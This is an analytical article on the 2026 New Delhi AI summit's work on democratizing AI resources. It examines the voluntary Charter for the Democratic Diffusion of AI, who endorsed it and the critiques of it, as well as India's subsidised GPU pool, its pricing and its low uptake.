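# Democratizing AI compute, data and models at the 2026 New Delhi AI summit

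## What the New Delhi summit meant by democratizing AI resources

The Indian government hosted the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023, and the first held in the Global South, the summit's term for the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. India organised the work around seven themes and set up a working group of governments for each. The group on "Democratizing AI Resources" dealt with the computing power, data, finished models and skilled people a country needs before it can make or run AI systems. Its two products were a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI (its spread to more people, firms and countries) and a plan for MAITRI, a platform through which countries would share such resources.

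### What goes into an AI system

The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* uses "AI compute" to mean the specialised hardware and software that train and run AI models. Most of the hardware consists of graphics processing units (GPUs). During training, large numbers of these chips process a body of data while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that data well. During inference, chips run the finished model to answer a user. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model without repeating the training, so weights are a resource in their own right.

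Companies concentrate chips where they can find capital, cheap and reliable electricity, and quick permission to build. Few countries offer all three, and poor countries rarely do.

Data shortages, by contrast, vary by language. Language models learn from text, and the amount of text online in a language has little to do with how many people speak it. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and for an outsized share of the high-quality text behind the leading models. Other rich-country languages also have substantial datasets, while languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have too little data.

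The places that have the chips produce the models. A United Nations scientific panel counted 59 notable American models and 35 Chinese ones for 2025, according to Ease My Prep, an Indian exam-preparation site and a weak source for these figures.

Skilled people are the hardest of the four resources to obtain. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the working group, told a summit panel that "infrastructure can be acquired, but expertise has to be developed" (Digital Watch, *Democratizing AI Building Trustworthy Systems for Everyone*, 2026). Engineers also tend to move to where the chips and salaries are, so a country can pay to train them and still lose them. India, unusually, is mostly short of chips, and its government ranks it among the top countries for AI skills.

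### How unequal access is

In 2025, University of Oxford researchers counted the places where customers can rent AI chips over the public cloud. They found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, interconnected data centres), spread across 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had chips suitable only for inference. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that also drew on Oxford research, put the number of countries at 32 in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

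A country can get onto a list like this with very little computing power. In a similar OECD dataset, described on the page *AI compute*, a cloud zone goes into the top tier whether it offers one top-grade GPU or many thousands, because cloud companies do not publish quantities. Australia and South Korea each have four AI data centres by the Oxford count, which the African news site iAfrica reported country by country. Yet Phillips Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, list both among American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. They also estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together hold less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana.

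Measures of quantity therefore show a much more unequal distribution than the figure of 33 countries does. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems, according to the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026, as covered in The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026). The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (October 2026) reports that Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and that only 5% of the region's data centres are ready for AI work.

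A country can also host chips without controlling them. The ITU found that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. South Africa, the only African country on the Oxford list, had four AI data centres, and iAfrica noted that foreign companies own all of them.

The gap in AI use is smaller than the gap in chips, but still wide. Microsoft publishes a quarterly estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. For January to March 2026, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put it at 27.5% in the Global North, the richer industrial countries, and 15.4% in the Global South. For April to June, the shares were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site that relayed the company's figures in September. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and the difference grew from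 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but the rate of use in the Global North was about 1.8 times that in the Global South in both quarters.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) bases these figures on anonymised records of activity on the company's own products, corrected for how many people have devices and how many use phones. Microsoft concedes that this may introduce bias. The error is probably largest in countries where most people go online by phone, many of which are poor. However, a separate World Bank comparison of companies is consistent with these figures: about 23% of formal firms in India report using some form of AI, against 43% in the United States.

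Microsoft attributes the gap in use to missing electricity, internet connections and digital skills. Its earlier *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. It also found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after allowing for income and internet access. A programme about AI resources would address only part of this gap, because better datasets would help with the language problem but cheaper GPUs would not help people without electricity.

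### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The first two summits focused on safety rather than access. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union discussed the risks of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and several governments later founded AI safety institutes. In Seoul in May 2024, governments called for a network of those institutes, and sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit in February 2025 widened the agenda to include sustainability, public-interest AI and access to infrastructure. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, but both signed in New Delhi, along with China, Russia and some ninety other countries. The term "AI safety" appears 15 times in the Bletchley declaration, 14 times in Seoul's, 6 times in Paris's and not at all in New Delhi's, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues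 (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

India arranged the New Delhi agenda under three "sutras", or guiding principles (People, Planet and Progress), and seven "chakras", the working groups. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a briefing from the Indian government's press office, lists their subjects:

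- human capital, meaning skills and the future of work
- inclusion for social empowerment
- safe and trusted AI
- science
- resilience, innovation and efficiency, which covered energy and climate
- democratizing AI resources
- AI for economic development and social good

India chaired every group alongside foreign co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. For the group on AI resources the co-chairs were Egypt and Kenya. The press office's figure of more than 100 participating countries covers all seven groups together. This one had more than 30, plus several international organisations, as Garg and his interviewer set out in Singh and Garg (2026), *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*

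### The issue note of November 2025

The group first met on 6 November 2025, in a 90-minute video call. Before the meeting, India sent governments a short issue note, attached to its *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting*. The note is the clearest statement of what the hosts had in mind before negotiation began.

The diagnosis is that AI needs compute, good datasets, advanced models and specialist talent, and that a few places hold most of all four. Many countries, above all in the Global South, therefore risk missing what AI could do for health care, farming, schooling, disaster management and public services. India also expects wider access to let more people invent things for more varied needs, make models more representative of the world's population and less biased, strengthen supply chains, and reduce the "systemic risks" it attributes to concentration. It expects shared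 computing centres to "reduce carbon concentration in existing clusters", which is a claim about where emissions occur. Whether total emissions fall would depend on how each new host country generates its electricity.

Garg later described the group's method as bottom-up, with no prior assumptions about what to include. The concerns he reports from its consultations match, almost item for item, the note India had circulated before the first meeting: scarce compute, limited datasets, the concentration of advanced models and talent in some regions, and a Global South that cannot take full part. India may have already sounded out other governments and judged their views well, or the note may have set the terms of the discussion.

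India's remedy is to develop foundational AI resources "as shared global Public Goods". This approach is based on India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems on which others build services. The best known are Aadhaar, a digital identity system, and UPI, a payment system. Garg describes the approach as layered, with government providing some layers and startups and private companies building others on top.

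The analogy fits some AI resources much better than others. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can be shut out. Datasets and model weights can come close, because they are files, and once the owner releases a file, another copy costs almost nothing. Compute is the opposite, because an hour of GPU time used for a Kenyan hospital's model is unavailable to an Egyptian university. Somebody has to buy the chip, power it, replace it after a few years and decide who waits. Governments can share compute, as they share large telescopes, but they need budgets and queues to do it. India partly acknowledges the difference in the note, which also mentions "shared compute hubs" and pooling, but it still puts compute, data and models under the same phrase.

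The note closes with three questions for governments:

1. How can international cooperation make foundational AI resources more accessible and affordable, particularly for the Global South?
2. What practical ways are there to pool and share AI infrastructure, so that AI ecosystems develop equitably?
3. What can development institutions, technology providers and advanced economies do to support access to models and infrastructure at an affordable price?

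The third comes nearest to the matter of money. It names the parties that might pay without suggesting what any of them should owe.

### Using, building, profiting, deciding

"Democratizing AI" can mean at least four things, which Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguished in a 2023 paper, *Democratising AI*: more people use AI, more people build or adapt it, more people share in the money it earns, or more people have a say over what developers build and release, and under what rules. One can happen without the others. A free chatbot that reaches every phone in a country greatly widens use without changing who builds AI, profits from it or makes decisions about it.

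India's note stresses access and affordability throughout, and it calls for "a wider range of stakeholders to participate in AI design and development". On sharing the economic gains, it offers only general language about equitable benefits and "balanced economic participation". It proposes no levy, fund or licensing term that would move money from one country to another. It also counts larger AI markets worldwide as a benefit, but these would enrich today's sellers at least as readily as new ones.

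The fourth meaning is missing, because none of the three questions concerns how a government without frontier developers might influence the existing ones. Singh and colleagues present the summit as being about who controls the foundational resources of AI, but in the issue note India asked who can afford them. Garg did raise governance at the summit, calling it one of the biggest challenges, but he meant rules for the sharing arrangements, and he added that a country need not control every layer of the technology. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, also report criticism about who had a say in the summit itself, including that corporations had captured it and that civil society groups were physically shut out.

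Indian officials use "democratizing" to mean reducing inequality within a country as well as between countries. w.media's *India lays the roadmap for democratizing access to AI* describes a white paper from the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser that treats the concentration of AI resources in a handful of global firms and urban hubs as the problem. The intended beneficiaries include people outside the big cities.

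People disagree about which of the two things India did ask for, using AI or building it, deserves the money. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argued on the same panel as Garg that the countries that gained most from electricity were those that adopted it fastest, not necessarily those that invented it. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells AI services and was announcing $50 billion of spending in the Global South. But the World Bank argues similarly in its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) that developing countries do not need to build the largest models, though they must adapt AI to their own languages and institutions rather than just import tools. Garg, however, heard members of the group worry about depending on infrastructure that belongs to someone else. A country that only uses AI has little recourse if a supplier raises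 prices or withdraws.

Adaptation lies between the two and costs far less than building from scratch. The OECD's middle tier includes a number of older and smaller GPUs that can fine-tune a model (train an existing one a little further on new data) but cannot train one from scratch. A government that wants to adapt models needs such chips, data in its own languages and weights that it may legally alter. It would need something on the scale of the Indiana site to compete with the leading developers. India's note uses "development" for both ambitions without specifying which to pursue.

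## The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

The working group's charter is a voluntary text that governments and international organisations could endorse separately from the summit's main declaration. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, a web page of the Indian government's AI programme, lists it as a separate document, alongside the declaration and ten others. Officials and reporters have mostly summarised the charter's aims in a sentence or two.

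### What endorsers agree to

The fullest official description is one sentence of the summit declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of the governments behind it. That sentence gives the Charter three purposes:

- to promote access to "foundational AI resources" (compute, data, models and skilled people)
- to support "locally relevant innovation", meaning AI that people build or adapt for the needs of their own country
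- to strengthen "resilient AI ecosystems", a phrase that the declaration leaves undefined

The group worries about depending on other people's infrastructure, so "resilient" probably means that a country's AI services should survive a foreign supplier raising its prices or pulling out. The word could equally refer to surviving power cuts.

Other accounts add little. Singh and colleagues repeat the three purposes almost word for word, and The Week (2026), an Indian news magazine, says the access should be affordable. The notes to Singh and Garg's interview call the Charter a "collective commitment", a stronger term than the declaration's "voluntary and non-binding framework".

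The declaration also includes the condition that endorsers pursue all this "while respecting national laws", so no endorser has to change its laws. A government that restricts chip exports or forbids hospitals to send patient records abroad can continue to do so.

None of these descriptions mentions a sum of money, a quota of chips or computing time, a deadline, or a duty to report progress. Indian officials had good reason to advertise such terms if they had won them, so their omission is fairly good evidence that the Charter has none. The three purposes, as described, apply equally to every endorser, whether it has tens of thousands of GPUs or none, and no particular endorser has to supply anything.

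A voluntary text can be more specific than this. At the same summit, thirteen AI companies agreed to publish statistics on how people use AI. *From Dialogue to Deployment* (Kulkarni, 2026), an article in the Indian nationalist weekly Organiser, reports that they are to do so by the next summit. Nobody can force the companies to comply, but in 2027 anyone will be able to check whether they did. It is hard to see how anyone would check whether a government had promoted access to foundational AI resources.

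### The declaration's passage on AI resources

The declaration has a section for each of the seven working groups. In the section on AI resources, the signatories first call digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity "prerequisites" for using AI. They then recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy" AI. Like India's issue note, that wording covers both building and using AI.

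The signatories then "take note of" the Charter. In United Nations practice, governments use that phrase to express neither approval nor disapproval. The signatories use a slightly warmer verb for two other summit products. They "recognize" the development of the Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools for testing AI systems, and "recognize" that a set of principles on energy-efficient AI would guide them. The declaration does not mention MAITRI, the working group's platform for sharing resources.

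Governments that signed the declaration acknowledged only that the Charter exists, but some accounts overstate its support. The notes to Singh and Garg's interview describe the Charter as "adopted" in the declaration. Jeremy McKey writes in *India & the Olympics of AI*, a commentary for Harvard's Ash Center, that the signatories endorsed it.

The sentence on the Charter is identical in the final text and in a draft dated 10 February, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), so the weak verb was not a last-minute concession. India later delayed the release by a day to collect more signatures, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, but the sentence did not change. The February draft is labelled "revised", so an earlier version may have been stronger.

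### Who endorsed it

The declaration has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries. Most lower figures are earlier counts. The total was 88 on 21 February, and ICSI (2026), India's professional body for company secretaries, records that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then raised it to 91.

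The list includes the United States, China and all 27 EU members, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. South Africa and Nigeria, two of the continent's largest economies, are missing. Their absence does not necessarily mean they objected, since Nigeria did endorse the Trusted AI Commons.

Far fewer governments endorsed the Charter than the declaration. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations. Kulkarni counts 22 countries, as does CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a think tank in Kochi. The figures would agree if three of the 25 were organisations, or if a few countries joined late. Either way, at least 67 endorsers of the declaration did not endorse the Charter. The working group that produced the Charter had more than 30 countries, so some of its members did not endorse it either.

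None of these three accounts names the endorsers, so it is unclear whether they include the United States and China, which hold most of the compute. CPPR reports that the United States did not endorse the Trusted AI Commons, a comparable voluntary text from the same summit, which is weak evidence that it did not endorse the Charter either. If both countries stayed out, the Charter is largely an agreement among governments that want AI resources, few of which have many to share.

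The low count may say little about the Charter's wording, because India's other voluntary texts drew about the same number of endorsers.

| Summit text | Endorsers | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | 90 countries and 2 organisations | India's Ministry of External Affairs |
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | 25 countries and organisations, or 22 countries | Singh and colleagues; Kulkarni and CPPR |
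| Principles on skilling and reskilling | 24 countries and organisations | Kulkarni |
| Trusted AI Commons | 22 countries and UNICEF | CPPR |
| Guidance note on AI governance | 22 countries | Kulkarni |
| Principles on resilient and efficient AI | 22 countries | Kulkarni |
| Alliance for inclusion through AI | 20 countries and UNICEF | CPPR |

The most likely explanation is that a core of twenty-odd governments was willing to sign most of what India proposed, whatever the subject. The rest signed only the declaration.

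### Objections to "democratic diffusion"

Critics have attacked the idea behind the Charter more than its text. Ahead of the summit's outcome, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald argued that democratisation has to mean power as well as access. Its models are India's Right to Information Act, which lets citizens scrutinise what the state does, and social audits, which let them check how officials run public work schemes. The article proposes extending such audits to AI. A farmer refused a subsidy by a government algorithm would then have some way to find out why and contest the decision, which cheaper GPUs would not provide.

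McKey makes a similar objection about states. Authoritarian governments can also spread AI quickly, and even in a democracy, rapid deployment can concentrate power and move faster than public debate. At the summit, democratizing AI meant access for countries, an aim so broad that the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Cuba and Iran could all accept it. That aim places no limit on what a government does with AI once it has it.

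This objection is correct, but it is partly about the word "democratic". If India had called the text a charter on access to AI resources, nobody would have expected it to make governments accountable to their citizens. The objection is stronger when applied to relations between countries, because the members who told Garg they worried about dependence were raising a matter of power. They wanted some independence from their suppliers as well as access to what the suppliers sell. Of the Charter's three stated purposes, only "resilient AI ecosystems" comes close to that goal.

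"Diffusion" also invites comparison with trickle-down economics, the theory that gains at the top eventually reach everyone else. The word suggests that a few places produce AI and the rest of the world receives it later, on the producers' terms.

Supporters reply, much as Microsoft's Natasha Crampton did, that a technology's spread produces more of the lasting economic gains than frontier research does. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) welcomes the Charter on these grounds. Supporters may well be right about the total gain, but the trickle-down objection is about who receives it. A country could become much more productive with rented AI and still pay a growing share of the proceeds to the company that rents it out.

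Kavita Bhatia, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, and her colleague Anurag Deb answer the objection more directly. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* reports that they want diffusion to turn developing countries from "AI takers" into "AI makers". In their version of diffusion, countries spread the means of making AI (compute, data and routes to deployment) as well as the finished tools. They point out that high-income countries host 86% of the world's top high-performance computing systems, while low-income countries have less than 0.1% of data-centre capacity.

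However, the examples Bhatia and Deb give are Indian programmes: a portal for renting subsidised chips, a data repository and a language project. These show that a large state can spread AI resources among its own people when it pays for them. The Charter is about diffusion between countries, which would require a government or company to pay for resources that people in another country use. Bhatia and Deb give no example of that.

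A third group of critics thinks that voluntary texts do nothing to reduce the concentration of AI. *AI Governance from the South*, by the Indian campaign group IT for Change, argues that mainstream AI governance, shaped largely by institutions in rich countries, keeps producing voluntary codes and ethical principles. It adds that regulators then focus on the risks that arise when a system is deployed and overlook the economic structure behind it. The Charter is also voluntary, although it came out of a summit in the Global South.

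CPPR makes a similar criticism of the New Delhi summit, which it says has an "antitrust blind spot". The summit's frameworks work with the existing AI industry and do nothing to change it, although CPPR thinks market power is more likely than the cost of regulation to limit AI's benefits. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, ran one of the few panels on competition.

Officials do not appear to have answered this point in their statements about the Charter. Governments can weaken a dominant supplier without suing it, for example by buying compute jointly or by insisting on contracts that let them move their data elsewhere. The published descriptions of the Charter include neither measure, although competition law itself is arguably a national matter that would be out of place in a charter on access.

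### Whether broad support required a non-binding text

Defenders of the Charter usually justify its weakness on diplomatic grounds. CPPR argues that India's opt-in design, with many separate voluntary texts, let nearly 100 countries take part without having to agree on a single binding one. Kulkarni adds that moving the discussion from AI's harms to its benefits helped governments that disagree about regulation reach agreement, and regards the summit's texts as necessary precursors to binding agreements.

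The American signature is the best evidence for this view. The United States had refused to sign in Paris, and in New Delhi the head of its delegation rejected global governance of AI, yet the country signed the declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed the declaration as another round of "generic voluntary" promises, Khaleej Times reported.

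The need for broad support justifies the weakness of the declaration, which has 92 endorsers, but not that of the Charter, which has about 25. Governments could decline the Charter and still sign the declaration, so India did not need a vague Charter to get the United States or China to sign the declaration. It could have asked the twenty-odd willing governments for more, such as contributions to a small joint fund or a yearly report on what each had shared. Those governments might have refused. Most countries short of AI resources are also short of money, and a fund without rich members would not have bought many chips.

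In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a more concrete framework for the UN's talks, which would link regional hubs, shared compute and multilingual datasets to a trust fund or credit mechanism. Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, so an agreement can include a funding mechanism without obliging anyone to pay.

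At a summit session on funding for public-interest AI, Garg also launched a working report on opening up computing resources, according to Digital India's *AI Resources Must Be Directed Towards Clearly Defined Public-Interest Outcomes*. Staff of the Rockefeller Foundation, a large American charity, took part, and one speaker gave specific estimates, in GPU-hours, of what a programme would need, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI*.

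### After the summit

There is little public evidence of what governments have done with the Charter since February. In April, NeGD (2026), the Indian government's e-governance agency, presented it as one of the summit's key outcomes in an episode of its online series. The same month, Singh and colleagues wrote that the challenge was now to put the summit's frameworks into practice. In the May interview, Garg said the real work was only beginning. The accompanying notes give no budget, timetable or first project for the Charter.

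CPPR named the UN's AI forum in July 2026 and the Geneva summit in 2027 as the next tests of India's approach. Both meetings offered a chance to give the Charter more substance. DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council in Washington, observes in *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) that the New Delhi summit produced no means of enforcement. It expects participants in Geneva to argue over whether global norms should be voluntary, binding or a mixture. Even without settling that argument, the endorsers could make the Charter considerably more useful by publishing what each of them has shared, and with whom, before they meet in Geneva.

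## India's subsidised pool of AI chips

The portal for renting cheap chips that Bhatia and Deb cited as an example of diffusion is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that India's cabinet approved in March 2024. Its budget is ₹103.7 billion, about $1.2 billion at ₹87 to the dollar. The newspaper column *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Nishant Sahdev, 2026) cites a Takshashila Institution estimate that over 40% of the budget is for compute. Private cloud companies buy and run most of the chips, and the government pays part of the user's bill.

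### From bid to allocation

The government invites cloud companies to bid an hourly price for each type of chip they offer. The lowest bid sets the price for that type, and other companies can join by matching it. Nineteen companies responded to the first call for bids, in August 2024, according to a ministerial answer in the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025).

The lowest bidder supplies first. For Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training large models, the company E2E had committed 700 chips. An executive at its competitor Yotta told CIO Insider that Yotta would offer the next 8,192 as soon as those ran out. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* that the scheme had 15 providers by August 2026.

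The first round brought in 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 of the newer H200s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The rest of the pool consists of AMD, Intel and Amazon chips and smaller Nvidia models, such as the L4, that are poorly suited to training.

Startups, smaller companies, universities, researchers, students and government bodies may apply. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science, describes two routes, the faster of which is for applicants who want no subsidy and need at most 50 GPUs and 5,000 GPU-hours. On this route, researchers with 150 citations, or with five papers cited at least five times each, count as senior and get chips automatically if any are free. Students and junior researchers need an endorsement from an authorised person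 at an institution, and startups need clearance from a government startup centre.

A committee reviews every larger request and every request for a subsidy, even one from a student who wants a single chip for an afternoon. It considers the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, as well as the team's experience. It then decides how many chips to grant and how much of the bill the state will pay, up to 40%.

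### What 100,000 GPU-hours cost

Ministers usually quote a price of ₹65 per GPU-hour, about 75 US cents. PIB, the government's press office, has attached that price to "more than 38,000 high-end GPUs", which is misleading because the figure is an average after subsidy and the best chips cost more. In July 2025 a minister told parliament that an H100 cost ₹92 an hour, according to Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. That is 60% of the lowest bid of ₹153, listed in PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), so it assumes that the committee has granted the full 40% subsidy. The B200, a newer Nvidia chip, was priced at ₹290.70 an hour before subsidy in the April 2026 bidding, according to telecomlive's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026). With the full subsidy it would cost ₹174.

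The Centre for Society and Policy lists commercial prices for the A100, an older Nvidia chip, of $3.67 to $4.10 an hour from international cloud companies and about ₹180 an hour from an Indian provider. At those rates, a job of 100,000 GPU-hours, which is 100 chips running for about six weeks, would cost $367,000 to $410,000 from the international companies or about ₹18 million from the Indian provider.

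| Price used | Per GPU-hour | 100,000 GPU-hours | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published IndiaAI average, after subsidy | ₹65 | ₹6.5 million | $75,000 |
| IndiaAI A100, full subsidy | ₹82 | ₹8.2 million | $94,000 |
| IndiaAI H100, full subsidy | ₹92 | ₹9.2 million | $106,000 |
| IndiaAI A100, no subsidy | ₹136 | ₹13.6 million | $156,000 |
| Indian provider's A100 | ₹180 | ₹18 million | $207,000 |
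| International cloud A100 | ₹319–357 | ₹31.9–35.7 million | $367,000–410,000 |

The job costs about a fifth of the international price on the published average, and about a quarter when A100s are compared with A100s. Most of the saving comes from the low bids, which take at least ₹18 million off the international bill. The subsidy takes off another ₹5.4 million. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because the international figures are list prices for one chip with no commitment, and someone buying 100,000 hours could usually negotiate a lower price. The international companies also include software tools and technical support that Indian providers may not match.

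Some of the winning bidders in the April round told telecomlive they doubted that bids could stay this low. Bidders in the same round complained of rising costs and of contracts too short to justify large investments, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*.

### How many chips, and how many in use

The official count includes GPUs that are "onboarded", meaning that a provider has agreed to supply them through the scheme. This count has been much higher than the number of working GPUs. In May 2025, officials expected about 46,000 GPUs within a fortnight, as Aryan (2025) reported in *India Likely to Possess 46K GPUs in a Fortnight*. In June, providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

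The pool had reached 38,231 GPUs by March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). At the summit, the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had promised another 20,000, but in July the portal still listed just over 38,000, according to Outlook Respawn's *India GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026). In October the government was still arranging to bring in 10,000 more. Even if all of them arrived in time, the pool would have less than half of the 100,000 GPUs targeted for the end of the year.

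Only a fifth of the chips India already had were in use in March 2026, according to telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026). The website veda.ng gives numbers from an Economic Times report on a letter from IndiaAI to its providers. The providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and the users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. These figures are second-hand, and they fit poorly with the portal, which showed 22,754 GPUs as allocated in November 2025. The portal may have counted approved GPUs that were never used, or projects that had already finished.

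But a senior official confirmed the basic problem in October, telling Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government was preparing to encourage providers to rent their chips at commercial rates to customers anywhere in the world until Indian demand picked up.

In parliament, Raghav Chadha, a member of the upper house, had complained that India had too few chips. He called a pool of about 34,000 very small for building advanced AI, according to *GPU Shortage, Not Funds, Chokes India's AI Dreams*. Both complaints can be right, because a national pool can be tiny next to one American company's data centres and still be more than local users can afford or get permission to use.

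### Who got the hours

Government bodies had 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, startups and smaller companies had 46, and researchers and universities had 27, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). By August there were 237 projects with 9.3 million GPU-hours between them, an amount the whole pool could supply in about ten days at full capacity.

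The number of projects doesn't show how unevenly the chips were shared out. One startup, Sarvam AI, received 4,096 of the first 4,423 GPUs allocated and 88% of the subsidy, according to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a 2025 press report that survives as a forum repost. Veda.ng gives the same subsidy, ₹987 million, and says Sarvam was to have the chips for six months. Running 4,096 GPUs for that long would take about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total the government later reported for all 237 projects, so the official total probably leaves out companies building large models.

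Sarvam has used its chips to build and release models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which the government lists among the mission's results. The state may get some of its money back, because the subsidy reportedly took the form of debt that could convert into a 1–2% government stake in the company.

People in the industry disagree about whether to concentrate the chips in a few organisations. In *India's AI compute race*, the journalist Akshita Singh (2026) quotes Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY, who would give subsidised GPUs to a few deserving organisations because scale matters so much for frontier models. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, would start with small allocations that researchers working on Indian languages and AI safety could get with little paperwork. He worries that the chips will otherwise go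 to institutions with staff to write proposals.

Users and suppliers complain more about the terms than about the price. Abhijeet Kate of digiCloud Solutions told Akshita Singh that the seven-day cap on leases puts longer jobs at risk, and that founders want predictable access more than cheaper chips. Kate also estimates that training takes about 80% of the hours, while more than 60% of the startups asking for access want to run finished models. A startup running a chatbot, for example, cannot easily build a business on chips it may lose the following week.

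### Is it a public utility?

"We treat compute as a public good," Vaishnaw said at the summit, according to Open Magazine's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Highlights Multilingual AI and Data Centre Push at Impact Summit* (2026). Two months earlier, the office of the Indian government's Principal Scientific Adviser had published a white paper, *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure*. The paper proposes treating compute, datasets and models as digital public goods, with the change introduced in phases. It is meant to help startups, small institutions and people outside the big cities, according to DSCI's *Summary of White Paper on Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (2026). The adviser's office can only recommend this, because the electronics ministry runs the IndiaAI Mission.

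At a summit session, Andrew Sweet of the Rockefeller Foundation asked Garg how India would govern compute if it were a utility like water or electricity, and whether India would ration access. Garg replied that the focus was "not on rationing but on intelligent prioritization", according to the transcript on Digital Watch.

An electricity company normally has to publish its prices, supply anyone in its area who pays them, and provide a reliable supply. IndiaAI publishes its prices but has no duty to serve everyone, since a committee can turn an applicant down or grant fewer chips than the project needs. Reliability is also in doubt. Subbarao points to past failures at AIRAWAT, a separate government supercomputer for AI, and says IndiaAI has not fully solved the problem of giving researchers a service they can plan around.

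Garg's "prioritization" is rationing by merit. Any shared pool needs some rationing when chips are scarce, but it is hard to see why a committee should ration a pool that is mostly idle. One possible reason is that applicants all want H100s while the smaller chips go unused. Subbarao says that many of the pool's GPUs suit inference better than training, but the published totals do not show which types are idle. For now the scheme works more like a research grant that must be spent on computing than like a utility. A utility would let any eligible user rent an idle chip at the published price. The government could start doing that, at least for small subsidised jobs, without buying more hardware.

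### White elephants

Speaking at the same session as Garg, Martin Tisné warned that countries might get compute and then find in a few years that nobody used the data centres. Tisné founded the public-interest AI organisation Current AI and was France's envoy for the Paris summit. He had heard from colleagues around the world of "white elephants" running far below capacity. He argued that a country also needs data in its own languages and well-funded open-source software, or it will have little to run on its chips.

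India's usage figures strongly support the prediction, but support the explanation less well. Telecomlive attributes them to slow installation, slow allocation and users who could not afford their share of the bill. More language data would fix none of these problems, and the quickest remedies are administrative. More data might still increase demand over time, and Subbarao agrees with Tisné that it matters: "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus".

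Sahdev objects to the spending itself, because the price of computing falls every year without India's help and chips are out of date within a few years. Sahdev would rather put public money into Indian-language data, which no global industry is competing to supply. This is a good argument against buying chips, but it was weaker against the original IndiaAI scheme, in which providers owned the machines and bore most of the cost when they stood idle. Low use is probably one reason the mission had received only ₹4 billion, or 3.9% of its budget, by February 2026.

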